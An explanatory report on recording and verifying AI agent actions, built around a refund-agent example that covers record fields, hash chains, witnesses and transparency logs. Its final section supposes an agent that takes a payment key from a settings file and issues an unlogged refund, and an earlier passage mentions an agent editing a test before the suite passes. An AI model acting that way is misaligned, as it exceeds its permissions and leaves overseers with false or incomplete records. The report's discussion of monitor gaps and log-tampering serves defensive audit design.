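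Complete independence is often too expensive or unavailable. Shi and DiFranzo therefore ask anyone who labels a result "verified" to name the validator, its source of evidence, how the validator is separate from the agent, and what happens if the check fails. If the two are not fully separate, the label should also disclose the shared assumptions and the remaining risk. For the refund code, an adequate label might read: "The shop's build server ran 40 tests on the delivered version. The agent could read the tests but not change them, and a failed test blocks deployment. The same developer wrote the task and the tests, and no test covers orders with two discounts."

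## What should the record of an action contain?

A label such as the one for the refund code describes how somebody checked a result. An auditor who reads it a month later also needs an account of the action itself, and some way to tell that the two belong together. For the $80 refund on order 4417, that account, the execution record, should answer eight questions:

| Question | Entry for order 4417 |
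|---|---|
| Who acted? | The shop's refund agent, with the versions of its model and software |
| For whom? | The shop |
| Under which authorization? | Permission to issue refunds, and the rule "refunds up to $100" |
| With what input? | Order 4417, $80, and the idempotency key |
| Through which tool? | The payment provider's refund tool |
| With what response? | Code 200, "refund issued" |
| When? | Sent at 14:02:10, answered at 14:02:11 |
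| With what checked outcome? | At 14:03, the provider's table held one $80 refund for the order |

The record should include versions as well as the agent's name, so that if refunds start failing on a Wednesday, the shop can check whether it changed the model on Tuesday. To show that an $80 refund was authorized, the record needs both the permission that allowed the agent to issue refunds and the rule that put $80 within the limit. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events, whereas auditing agents requires a link between intent, delegation, authorization and execution. For the refund, a simple link would be an identifier shared by the policy gate's decision and the execution record.

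The idempotency key belongs with the input because it helps distinguish a retry from a second refund. The record also needs more than one timestamp. After a timeout, the shop knows when it sent the request and when it stopped waiting, but not whether or when the provider booked the refund.

### Three published formats

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes a receipt with six fields:

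*R* = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, *t*, σ⟩

The record of an action should contain an identifier for the action, the name of the tool, a hash of the arguments, a hash of the data the tool returned, the time, and a signature. A wrapper between the agent and its tools hashes the arguments, forwards the call and hashes the result. It then passes everything to a separate service, which signs the record.

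Morrow and Sogomonian's execution receipt centers on an outcome claim, which contains a status, the outputs, a completion time and free-form details. The receipt also identifies the request, the actor, anyone who delegated authority to the actor, and the inputs. The executing system signs the claim at the time of making it, because a separate logging program might later record something different.

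*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) defines the most detailed format. SCITT is an IETF architecture for registering signed statements in a log that outsiders can check. The format, called AgentInteractionRecord, has 34 fields, many optional. It includes an entry for each tool call, with the tool's identity, hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the call was meant to write anything.

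| Question | Gupta | Morrow and Sogomonian | Emirdag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | No field | Actor | Agent, version and operator |
| For whom? | No field | Chain of delegators | Principal (optional) |
| Under which authorization? | No field | Chain of delegators | List of policies; permissions and delegation (optional) |
| With what input? | Hash | Inputs | Hash; summary (optional) |
| Through which tool? | Tool name | No field | List of tool calls |
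| With what response? | Hash | Outputs | Hash |
| When? | One time | Request, completion and receipt | Completion and capture |
| With what outcome? | No field | Claimed status and details | One of five states |

Emirdag's format is an individual Internet-Draft, like the now expired one by Morrow and Sogomonian. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has endorsed neither. Emirdag's is due to expire on October 15, 2026, and in late July the IETF's website listed only its first version and no responsible area director. Neither draft reports a trial, so they are better read as lists of fields to consider than as established practice.

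### Which actions need a record?

Emirdag requires exactly one record for every "material action". An action is material if it does at least one of the following:

- transfers value, which includes initiating or authorizing a transfer
- creates, changes or ends a legal obligation
- accesses, changes or transmits regulated data
- produces a decision that materially affects somebody's rights or interests
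- commits a change to an outside system that nobody can trivially undo

The refund is material because it initiates a transfer of value, even if the request times out and the agent receives an error. The notice to the customer is material under the last criterion because nobody can recall it from her inbox. Looking up her address may qualify as access to regulated data, and so may a read-back if the refund table contains personal details.

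Emirdag adds that developers should treat any autonomous action with externally observable consequences as material. This rule is broad, but a narrower one can miss a lot. If the shop recorded only refunds above $50, it would have no record of a fault that issued a hundred $20 refunds.

It may also be worth recording actions that a safeguard stopped. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), another Internet-Draft, distinguishes whether an action was permitted from what the agent did, and it covers actions that were stopped. If the gate blocks an $8,000 refund, a record of the block is evidence that the gate worked. Emirdag's format has no outcome state for blocked actions. The closest is "failed", which would also cover a refund that the gate allowed but the provider rejected.

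### An accurate record of a refund that never happened

Suppose the provider's tool returns "refund issued" for order 4417, but the refund table doesn't change and the customer doesn't get her $80. The wrapper hashes the response and the signing service signs the receipt. A month later, an auditor obtains the original response, hashes it and gets the same value as in the receipt. The signature also verifies, and every entry in the record is accurate even though the refund was never made.

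The result hash is computed from the response *r*, not from *S′*, the state of the outside system after the call. If two runs return the same response but only one issues a refund, their receipts will differ only in their identifiers, times and signatures, so the receipts alone cannot show which customer was paid.

The attestation layer's receipt is evidence that the wrapper sent a particular call and received particular data. Gupta's claim that the layer records "proof of what was actually executed" is broader than this evidence supports. The receipt is still better evidence than the agent's own summary, because the language model did not write the receipt.

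An outcome field does not solve the problem if its value comes from the same response. Morrow and Sogomonian leave the relying party to compare the claimed outcome with the expected one. Their receipt has no separate field for the expected outcome, so the auditor has to find out elsewhere that the shop wanted one refund and one message.

Emirdag's five states are *completed*, *failed*, *partially completed*, *reversed* and *pending confirmation*. A program could choose "completed" as soon as it received code 200, because the draft does not require it to check the outside system first. According to the draft, the evidence shows what somebody recorded and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the action was correct.

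The draft also has no state for an unknown outcome. After a timeout, the closest state is "pending confirmation", although no confirmation may be coming. "Reversed" would suit a refund that the bank returns three weeks later, but the draft doesn't explain how a completed action becomes a reversed one when nobody can change a record the log has accepted. The obvious solution would be to add a second record that points to the first.

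### Adding the check to the record

To support an outcome verdict, the record needs five more entries, all of which concern the read-back:

- **The postcondition.** For order 4417, this is exactly one refund, totaling $80, and exactly one message. The shop should put the postcondition or its hash in the record before the agent acts.
- **The query.** The checker asked the provider's live table for all refunds on the order, and the mail service's outbox for all messages about it.
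- **The answer.** The record should contain the rows that came back as well as the result "true". If the checking program misread them, an auditor can then find the error.
- **The time.** A check at 14:02:12 that found no refund may simply have come too early. The shop should keep that reading as well as the one from 14:03, because together they show how long the refund took to appear.
- **The checker.** The record should identify the program that ran the query, its version, and the account it used. If the agent checked its own work, this entry should show it.

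Emirdag's format can record part of this. A read-back would appear in the list of tool calls as a call that wrote nothing, with hashes of the query and the answer. But no standard field would mark it as the check on the refund or link it to a postcondition, and the hashes alone would not show how many refunds the query found.

The checked outcome should have its own field and never overwrite the claimed one. When a record contains "completed" as the claim and "false" as the result of the check, the shop has found a false success. If the checker replaced "completed" with "failed", the record would look as if the agent had admitted the failure, and the shop could not count its false successes.

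### Statements made after the action

A read-back happens after the action, sometimes weeks later, when the original record is already signed. Software developers have a similar problem because they test and scan a program after building it. One solution comes from in-toto, an open framework for verifiable claims about how software was produced.

In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines each claim as a statement with three main parts. The subject identifies the software by name and hash, the predicate type gives the kind of claim, such as a test result, and the predicate contains the claim itself. *Kettle* (2026), which describes a system for attested builds, explains that test results, code reviews and vulnerability scans can all use this structure, and that one piece of software can accumulate several statements over its life.

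The file containing a refund's execution record has a hash, just as a software file does, so the shop could issue statements about it. It could issue one at 14:03, when the refund appears in the provider's table, and another after 30 days, when the shop checks whether the bank has returned the money. Neither statement would alter the original record.

SLSA's *Verification summary* is a closer model for the check itself. SLSA is a framework that grades how well a software build is protected against tampering. Its summary records the verifier, the time of verification, the policy, the attestations the verifier examined, and the result. For the refund, the policy would be the postcondition, and the attestations would be the execution record and the signed answer to the read-back. Version 1.1 of the format can also record the versions of the verifier's components.

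The format needs two changes for this use. The result can only be PASSED or FAILED, so a query that timed out would need a third value. The list of attestations is also optional, so that people can rely on a verifier without seeing all the evidence and a software company, for example, can keep the details of its build process confidential. A shop that expects an audit should fill in the list, or the auditor will have to trust the verifier.

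SLSA also requires consumers to accept a summary only if they trust its signer to sign for the verifier it names. The same rule would be useful for refunds, because without it an agent with its own signing key could issue a summary that names the shop's checker as the verifier.

### Recording a test run

For the code that calculates refunds on discounted orders, the read-back is a test run. Recording only "All 40 tests passed" is not enough, because a reader cannot tell which version the harness tested or how. A useful record includes at least the command, the exit status, the hash of the tested version, the environment, and the names of any failed tests.

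The command shows which tests ran, which matters because an agent could truthfully report no failures after running only the tests for orders without a discount. The exit status is a number that a program returns when it ends, normally zero for success. The harness should take it directly from the test program. If a command passes the test output to a second program, many command shells return the second program's status by default, so a failed test run can end in zero.

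The environment includes the operating system, library versions and any relevant settings. If a library changes how it rounds, the same code may pass on the agent's machine and fail on the shop's server. The record should name the failed tests so that somebody can repeat them. It should also show which tests never ran, because a suite that aborts after three passing tests has no failed tests to report. OpenTelemetry's *Test*, part of a widely used set of conventions for monitoring data, lists "skipped", "aborted", "timed out" and "in progress" as possible states of a test suite, besides success and failure.

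The test-result statement from in-toto covers much of this. It has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a web address, and separate lists of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. The hash of the tested software is in the subject of the surrounding statement. There is no separate field for the command, the exit status or the time, so the configuration entries would have to point to files with that information. *Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)* (2022), an earlier proposal for claims about software, includes this kind of information in the claim, counting invocation parameters, configuration files and environment variables as conditions that can give rise to a claimed property.

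If an agent wrote the code, the shop may also want to know how the agent made the change. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the usual inventories of software components list what a program contains, but don't let anyone trace a change to a session, model or set of tools, or find out whether a human reviewed it. The paper reuses the building blocks of supply-chain attestations to also record the work process. For the refund code, such a record could show that the agent edited a test shortly before the suite passed, which neither the exit status nor the list of passed tests would reveal.

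### Hashes or stored content?

A hash can confirm that a stored request or response is unchanged, but nobody can reconstruct a long one from its hash. If the shop deletes the request for order 4417 and keeps only the argument hash, the auditor can see that the agent called the refund tool but not what amount it requested.

This already causes difficulties in Gupta's design, where small "audit agents" read the receipts and look for actions that break the operator's rules. They can detect a forbidden tool from its name, but they can't enforce a $100 refund limit, because the argument hash doesn't show whether the refund was for $80 or $8,000. They would need the arguments themselves, and the receipt has no field for the arguments or their location.

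Gupta reports that, in an experiment with 150 episodes, signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the sequence of actions 85% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary log monitoring. These figures are hard to rely on. A system without the verifier scored 62% on the same measure, although it presumably had no signed receipts. Gupta also gives a false-alarm rate below 7% in the text but 9% in the results table. Even a perfect score would show only that someone could recover the order of the calls, which they could do without knowing what any call contained.

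Verification can miss changes to a log's stored content if the hash doesn't cover it. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired in September, describes a log that keeps each action's inputs and outputs as text. But the hash for each row covers only the row number, session, type of action, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. Someone could change an output from "refund failed" to "refund issued", and the log would still pass the prescribed verification. The draft nevertheless claims that a change to any field is detectable. It deliberately leaves outputs out of the hash so that developers can shorten them, and the reference program cuts them off after 2,000 characters.

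Automatic deletion of secrets can also remove important content. Stone requires programs to blank out any input whose name contains words such as "password", "token" or "key". An input named `idempotency_key` matches that rule, so the log would lose the value that distinguishes a retry from a second refund.

Exact copies matter because a hash depends on every character. A program that exports the request from a database might write the amount before the order number instead of after it. The request would mean the same thing, but its hash would no longer match, and an auditor might wrongly suspect tampering. The shop should store the request exactly as the wrapper hashed it, or use a fixed way of writing such data, as Emirdag requires for the record as a whole.

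Short values have the opposite problem, because anyone who has the hash can guess them. Emirdag lets an operator remove a sensitive field and leave a "redaction receipt" with the field's location, the hash of the original value, the rule that required the removal, and the time. If the field is a refund between $0.01 and $200.00, there are only 20,000 amounts to try, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second. The shop can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the value before hashing it. It needs to keep that number private and be able to find it when an auditor asks.

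The strongest reason to store hashes instead of complete content is that the content takes up space and often includes personal data, which the shop may have to delete later. But investigations usually start with questions nobody anticipated, so it helps to have the full content. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an Internet-Draft on records of agents' conversations, favors complete records that cover messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events. Such a record would help explain why an agent chose the wrong amount, but it contains far more than anyone will need for most refunds.

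For order 4417, the record could reasonably keep the short facts in readable form: the order number, the amount, the idempotency key, the provider's response, and the read-back with its answer. For the customer's email and the agent's full context, it would contain only hashes and the location of the stored copies. If the shop later has to delete those copies, an auditor can still establish what the agent requested and what the refund table showed, but probably not why the agent decided on $80.

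## What do signatures and hash chains prove about a record?

An auditor who receives the execution record for order 4417 needs to know whether anyone changed it after the action. The signature covers only that record, so it doesn't show whether the shop deleted a neighboring record or signed a different version last week. Developers therefore link signed records in a hash chain, where each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) specifies such a chain in detail. It is only an individual Internet-Draft from July 2026, but its rules are precise enough to work through attacks on paper.

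### Three linked records

Suppose the agent requests a refund for order 4417, and the request times out after the provider has booked the refund. A retry without an idempotency key then pays the customer a second time, and the agent sends her a notice. The shop's recorder makes three records. The fingerprints in this example are invented and have two characters instead of the usual 64.

| Number | Action and outcome | Link to previous record | Entry hash |
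|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refund request, timed out | 5e | a4 |
| 1 | Retry of the refund request, executed | a4 | 7c |
| 2 | Notice to the customer, executed | 7c | d9 |

The recorder computes each entry hash like this, where SHA-256 is a standard hash function:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(JCS(record *i* without its signature))

JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, is a fixed way of writing data in JSON, a common text format. It sets the order of the field names, the spacing and the form of the numbers, so the shop's recorder and an auditor's program get the same hash from the same data, even if different people wrote the two programs years apart.

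JCS does not prevent errors that occur when a program misreads the file. If a record contains the name "amount" twice, many programs silently keep the last value, but another might keep the first. A widely used number format cannot store 9007199254740993 exactly, so many programs change it to 9007199254740992 without a warning. Msebenzi requires the verifier to reject such files before hashing anything, but the reference program does not yet reject every number that is too large.

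The entry hash in Msebenzi's records covers every field except the signature. A program may store the same signature in a different encoding, and if the hash covered the signature, this would break the link to the next entry even though nothing in the record had changed. Covering all the other fields avoids the gap in Stone's log format, though Msebenzi's records contain a tool's arguments and result only as hashes.

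Record 0 has no predecessor, so the recorder computes its link, 5e, from the format version, the session's identifier and the word "genesis". This ties the chain to one session. Msebenzi puts the three values in a JSON object. If it joined them into one string instead, version "x/0" with session "123" would give the same string as version "x/01" with session "23", and somebody could move records from one session to the other.

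Finally, the recorder signs each record.

### The order of the checks

An auditor's verifier needs only the file and the shop's public key. It takes these steps and stops at the first failure:

1. Read the file under the strict rules for names and numbers.
2. Find the public key that the records name, without falling back on a different source.
3. Reject the records if they give an unsafe web address for the key.
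4. Compute the key's thumbprint, which is a hash of the public key, and compare it with the thumbprint in each record.
5. Check that each record's number matches its position in the file.
6. Recompute the canonical text and the entry hash.
7. Compare each link with the entry hash of the previous record.
8. Recompute a separate fingerprint of the request, which covers the tool and its arguments but not the outcome.
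9. Verify the signature.
10. Check that the times do not run backward by more than a set tolerance.
11. Check the checkpoint, a signed summary at the end of the file, if there is one.
12. Report the chain as valid.

Msebenzi places the thumbprint check before the signature check so that a substituted key can't pass just by verifying its own signatures. Suppose a thief replaces the key on the shop's website with his own and re-signs the records. The signatures verify under his key, but the records still contain the thumbprint of the shop's real key, so step 4 fails.

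The order probably matters less than the check itself, since a verifier that runs both steps will reject these records in either order. A thief who also replaces the thumbprints passes both steps, because he can sign any content. To catch him, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the shop's thumbprint from an earlier date or another source, because a valid chain shows only that the records are consistent with each other. Msebenzi therefore requires the verifier to report which key it used and where it found that key.

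### Five attacks on the chain

Suppose an employee who can edit the file but does not have the signing key wants to hide the duplicate refund. He changes the outcome of the retry from "executed" to "blocked". The signature on the retry then fails, and its entry hash changes from 7c to, say, 3b, which no longer matches the link 7c in the notice. If he changes that link to 3b, the signature on the notice also fails.

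If the employee deletes the retry, the notice moves up to position 1 but still has the number 2. Its link is still 7c, but the record now before it has the hash a4. The employee cannot correct the notice's number or link without breaking its signature.

**Dropping the notice.** If the employee removes the last record, the other two still have the right numbers, links and signatures, so the chain passes. He can then remove the retry in the same way, which leaves a single refund request that timed out and no trace of the duplicate refund. Msebenzi requires every format of this kind to make the removal of any record detectable "from the records alone", but in this chain, removing records from the end is undetectable.

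The checkpoint is meant to close this gap. It contains the number of records (here 3) and the last entry hash (d9), so it doesn't match a shortened file. But the checkpoint is optional, so the employee can delete it and the file still passes. If the shop signs checkpoints regularly, he can also substitute an old one from when the chain had only one record. The auditor has to know from another source that a recent checkpoint should exist.

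The shop, or anyone who has stolen its signing key, can change the retry to "blocked", recompute every later hash, sign the records again and add a new checkpoint. The new chain is valid, so only someone who kept the old chain, or at least its last fingerprint, can show that the record once ended in d9.

The shop can also equivocate, which means keeping both chains and showing its accountant the one with the duplicate refund and a bank the one without it. Each chain passes every check, and neither recipient alone can detect that the other version exists.

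| Attack | Needs the signing key? | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the retry | No | The chain and the signatures |
| Deleting the retry | No | The chain |
| Dropping the notice | No | A recent checkpoint or a witness |
| Rewriting and re-signing everything | Yes | A witness or an earlier copy |
| Keeping two versions | Yes | A witness, or recipients who compare their copies |

### Witnesses

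A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores the length and latest fingerprint of a hash chain. For the refund, it would store "3" and "d9". Help Net Security's August 2026 article *Halo-record* describes this arrangement for an open-source package by Brian Kuan. The package writes each agent action as a line in a file, and each line includes a hash of the previous line.

Anyone can check that file without a key, which suggests that anyone who can write to it can also change it and recompute the hashes. Help Net Security describes a chain that only the operator holds as proof that nobody altered or reordered a record, but not that the operator recorded everything. In the article's example, the operator deletes the records of an embarrassing Tuesday and re-seals the chain. The operator could alter records the same way, so the chain rules out alteration and reordering only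 if nobody has re-sealed it.

An auditor can still use the witness's two numbers after the chain has grown. If the chain now has 500 records, she recomputes the hashes from the start and checks that the third is still d9. Each hash depends on its own record and all earlier ones, so a change to any of the first three records would change the third hash.

This works only if the auditor gets the numbers from the witness, not the shop. The witness must also keep its old readings and not silently accept two different fingerprints for the same chain and length. A witness that the shop runs itself is useful to the shop but, as Help Net Security points out, proves nothing to a customer. Kuan hopes to fund the package with a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, though the attacks above support it.

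The shop can also rewrite a record unnoticed between readings. If the witness takes a reading every hour on the hour and the retry happens at 14:02, the shop has 58 minutes to change that record. A similar gap can open before the record is signed. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) explain in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that signing each record before an agent may proceed makes requests queue behind the latest link. Signing a little later is faster, but an edit made before the signature leaves no trace, so they treat the delay as a security decision.

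Someone who keeps an old copy of the records can do part of a witness's work without intending to. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that, in their own system, an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite past records and sign them again. Only customers who had exported the records earlier could prove the change. A shop's business partner who downloads the records every month therefore has some protection even without a formal witness.

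### A log that someone else runs

SCITT, the IETF architecture behind Emirdag's record format, builds a fuller service around the same idea. The IETF published it in June 2026 as a standards-track document, RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). A companion document, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), specifies the web requests for such a service and was awaiting final editing in August. The architecture's use cases come from software supply chains, and its publication does not make any format for agents' records a standard.

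SCITT separates three roles. The issuer signs a statement, the transparency service keeps the log, and the relying party checks the result and decides what to do with it. In the refund example, these could be the shop, a specialized logging company and the auditor. The shop sends the logging company its signed record, or only a hash if the record is too large or sensitive. The company verifies the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the record to the log and returns a signed receipt.

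The receipt contains a proof that the record is in the log. In one common design, the service hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To check a record, the auditor needs only three other hashes if the log has eight entries, and about 20 if it has a million. She combines them with the record's hash to recompute the final hash, then checks the service's signature on it. She can do this offline, without the shop's help or the rest of the log.

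The service must also prevent anyone from changing, deleting or reordering entries, and ensure that everyone sees the same sequence. A dishonest service could break these rules, just as the shop could keep two chains. Auditors with access to the log can look for inconsistencies, and an issuer can register the same statement with several services so that nobody has to rely on just one.

#### The custodian in Emirdag's draft

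Emirdag applies these roles to agents. The operator is the issuer, and an "Evidence Custodian" runs the log. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. If the operator is also the custodian, Emirdag considers the protection against tampering void. An auditor should therefore check who runs the log before relying on its receipts.

Each agent has its own chain, in which the recorder computes the fingerprints like this:

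chain hash = SHA-256(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time of action ‖ agent's identifier)

The sign ‖ means the values are joined end to end. They are all in the record's header, so someone can check the links without reading about the customer's refund. The header still shows when and how often the agent acts, so Emirdag wants access to it restricted as well.

Before admitting a record, the custodian checks that the record's link and number continue the chain. If the custodian already holds the refund request, the retry and the notice, it refuses a new version of the retry. The shop can no longer drop the notice without being detected, because the custodian has its own copy of the chain and has issued a receipt for record 2. The custodian cannot invent records for the shop, because it does not have the shop's signing key.

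Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who collude can fabricate, suppress or change records without being detected by anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts. Registering each record with a second, unrelated custodian would make this harder.

Emirdag's draft is also unfinished. Birkholz and colleagues require receipts in a standard format, but Emirdag leaves full alignment with that format to a later revision. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes an alternative way to register agents' actions.

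### A false record with a valid signature

Suppose the provider rejects the refund, but the shop's server signs a record with the outcome "executed". A second later, a witness stores the fingerprint and a custodian issues a receipt. Every check described above passes, and will still pass in ten years, whether the false outcome was a lie or an honest mistake. Msebenzi states that a verifier can detect a later change to signed content, but not dishonesty at the moment of signing.

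The chain still makes some lies harder, because the shop has to decide what to record before it knows whether a customer will complain or what evidence she will have, and it cannot change the record afterwards. This constrains someone who wants to cover up a particular refund, but not a faulty program that records every rejected refund as executed, because that error doesn't depend on knowing who will complain.

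Msebenzi lists several other things that these records do not prove:

- **Which model acted.** The name and version of the software come from the operator's own program.
- **Whether the result was correct, useful or safe.** An operator can honestly record a harmful action.
- **Whether anything arrived.** A record can refer to a payment without showing that the customer received the money or the goods.
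- **Whether the signer is independent.** The operator signs its own records. Even when an outside log stores their fingerprints, Msebenzi forbids operators to describe them as attested by a third party, because the log has no information about the action.

The draft also has a field that is meant to link the record to the policy gate's decision before the action, but no deployed program resolves that field to a real approval. For now, an auditor needs another way to find out whether the gate allowed the refund.

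An entry in a SCITT log has similar limits. Birkholz and colleagues point out that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement, not that the statement is true. Issuers may also register some statements and withhold others. Relying parties should therefore refuse statements without a receipt, though this does not help with a refund that the shop never recorded. Unless the service guarantees otherwise, statements may appear in the log in a different order from the one in which the issuer signed them. If the shop registers the notice before the retry, an auditor should not conclude that the customer heard about the refund before the retry happened.

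### Who holds the key

Anyone with the signing key can produce a chain that verifies, so the agent should not have access to the key. Emirdag requires operators to keep it in a hardware security module, which signs data without releasing the key, or in something equally resistant to tampering. The device should be separate from the program that captures the actions. Oswal and Cadeddu use a separate key for each customer and keep it in a key-management service that never exports it.

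These measures make a key hard to copy, but they do not stop its owner from misusing it. An employee with permission to request signatures can send the device a false record and get a valid signature on it. The shop can reduce this risk by letting only the recorder request signatures and by keeping a list of the requests.

Emirdag requires a new key at least once a year, with each key change recorded in the chain. In Msebenzi's format, changing the key doesn't break the chain, because the links depend on the records' content. But the shop has to publish the new public key before using it, or verifiers won't be able to check honest records. It should also keep the old public keys available as long as anyone may want to check the records they cover.

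If the transparency service that runs the log stops publishing an old key, auditors can no longer check receipts signed with that key using the service's published keys alone. Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud therefore require an auditor who holds a receipt to keep the matching key. The auditor can also ask the service for a new receipt signed with its current key.

A stolen key also casts doubt on records dated before the theft. A thief who takes the shop's key in June can sign a record and date it April. A witness's reading from May helps because records that match it must have existed before the theft. If someone steals the key of the log itself, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll the log back to a point before the theft. This is sensible, but it is an exception to the rule that nobody can delete entries, so auditors should keep their own copies of records and receipts.

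### What the times are worth

The time in a record comes from the shop's own clock. The shop can sign a record on Friday and date it Monday, as long as that date fits the times of the records before it. Msebenzi therefore forbids verifiers from treating the time as evidence of when an action happened. They may only check that the times in a chain do not run backward by more than some tolerance, which is needed because computers' clocks can disagree even when no one has tampered with them.

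A witness can establish the latest time at which a record could have been made. If the witness stored d9 at 14:05 by its own clock, the notice's record and the two before it existed by then. This does not show how long before 14:05 the shop made them. To prove that it made a record no earlier than 14:00, the shop would have to include something in it that nobody could have predicted before then, such as a random number that the auditor published at 14:00.

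Emirdag's custodian accepts a record only if it arrives within five minutes of the time the operator says it captured the action. The record can give any earlier time for the action itself, so the shop could still register a refund today and date it last week. The record would at least show the long gap between action and capture.

### Exports that may be incomplete

An auditor usually receives an export covering a set period, such as all the refund records for September. An export of 400 records may have a valid signature on every record and still lack the last 20. Oswal and Cadeddu require each export to state which period it covers and to include a field for whether it is complete for that period. If the program cannot determine whether the export is complete, the field must be "false". They report that their own system once got this wrong and that they have fixed it.

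The field is the operator's own statement and can be false, but the auditor can test it against a witness's readings. If the witness recorded a total of 5,000 records at the end of August and 5,420 at the end of September, the export should contain 420 records, not 400. Its first record should link to the August fingerprint, and its last should have the September fingerprint. If all of this matches, the export contains everything the shop added to the chain between the two readings, but refunds that never reached the recorder would still be missing.

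Someone also has to check that the verifier works. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a verifier that, for fifty days, reported it was ready while checking nothing. Its status was based on the absence of errors, and a disconnected verifier finds no errors. Msebenzi's published test files include a record altered after signing, which every conforming verifier must reject. The shop could run a test like this every day and raise an alarm if the altered record passes or the verifier returns no result.

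## How can anyone know that no action went unrecorded?

Suppose the shop's agent can also run command-line programs, and the refund tool returns an error. The agent finds the payment provider's secret key in a settings file and writes a short script that sends the refund straight to the provider, so the request never passes through the recorder. At the end of September, the shop's chain contains 420 valid refund records and the witness's count matches, but the provider has made 421 refunds.

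Trace completeness means that every effect within a stated boundary has a record. If the boundary is "all refunds the agent makes from the shop's account", the script's refund breaks it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains why a better chain would not help. If the agent had made only the 420 recorded refunds in September, the shop would have submitted the same entries, with the same signatures, hashes and checkpoints, so no calculation on those entries can show whether a refund is missing. Although the entries cannot establish that the agent never exceeded its limit, an auditor can still use them to catch a violation. One authentic record of a $500 refund, together with a complete list of the agent's permissions, proves that the agent exceeded its limit.

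The same paper cites a recent preprint's test with 28 injected omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that an agent's harness kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The hash chain's failure is expected, since a chain built from a false log is still consistent with itself. The outside log's result covers only those 28 cases.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes two measures for such logs. The Action Coverage Rate measures whether the actions that matter appear in the record, and Record Fidelity measures whether each recorded action has enough fields for someone to reconstruct it. The shop's coverage of refunds for September is 420/421, or 99.8%. Nobody could compute that from the shop's log alone, because the total of 421 comes from the provider.

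### Four places for a recorder

| Position | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Prompts, plans and the calls the harness makes | Anything the harness fails to log, and whatever its scripts do on their own |
| In a wrapper around the tools | Arguments, responses and errors of the wrapped tools | Unwrapped tools and scripts |
| At a gateway that alone holds the credentials | Every request to the systems behind it | The agent's reasons, and what those systems do after they answer |
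| In the system that receives the action | Every change it makes, by whatever route | Blocked or lost requests, the agent's reasons, and effects elsewhere |

A recorder inside the agent can show why the agent chose a refund of $80, but it depends on the program it is supposed to document. It would also miss the script. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on monitoring agents from the operating system, describes application-level tracing as unable to detect system actions outside the agent's process. Monitoring system calls would catch the script, but it wouldn't provide enough context to distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one.

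A wrapper runs code around each tool function. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), an audit wrapper writes log entries before a call, after it, and when the call raises an error. A call that times out still leaves the first entry, which in the paper's short code example contains the time, session, function name and phase. A shop would have to add the arguments, or the log would show a refund call without an amount.

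Khare, in *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, describes similar gaps in AgentTrace, his open-source recorder for coding agents. A hook receives only the events that the host program sends, and it may start after the session has begun. An MCP proxy records only the requests that pass through it. Khare wants reports to list such gaps next to the result of the integrity check, such as that the recorder did not observe network activity outside the proxy. Listing them takes little work and is more honest than showing only a green badge, though developers can list only the gaps they know about.

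A gateway is a separate program between the agent and the tools. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies one that inspects each tool call and response and writes an audit entry for both. If the agent can also reach the provider directly with a key from a settings file, the gateway misses those calls, just as a wrapper would. It captures every refund request only if nothing else holds a working key.

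The receiving system's records are the best evidence of effects. The provider's refund list includes the script's refund because the provider made it, but the list doesn't show which rule allowed a refund, or which agent requested it if several share an account. Every night, the shop can use the idempotency keys to match the provider's list against its own records. Any refund missing from the shop's records is an unrecorded effect, while a record with no matching refund means the request failed or is still pending. This check would have caught the script within a day, but it doesn't work for a mail service whose outbox nobody can read.

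Completeness also depends on when the record is written. If the gateway writes its record only after the provider answers, and crashes in between, the refund has no record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from August, requires high-risk systems to write a record before any action that modifies external state. Sharif's main reason is that a record written afterwards cannot show that a policy check came first, but the rule also keeps a crash from leaving an action unrecorded. The log may then contain records of actions that never took place.

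### Proof of Execution

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026), who both work at the company AlphaBitCore, try to design a system so that its records are necessarily complete. They describe an execution as a triple *x* = (*C*, *T*, *R*).

*C* is the contract. It specifies the party the agent acts for, the capabilities the agent may use, the policy version, and when the contract is valid, and it points to a list of revocations. The refund agent's contract might allow refunds of up to $100 between 14:00 and 15:00.

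*T* is the event stream, which contains a signed event for each step. Each event lists the events that caused it, so *T* is a graph. A hash chain links the events in the order the recorder stored them. An event with an effect also contains the capability used, a reference to the approval, and a hash of the change.

*R*, the replay context, contains what someone would need to rerun the execution: the versions of the planner, model, policy and tool definitions, any random seeds, and saved copies of outside inputs such as the provider's response.

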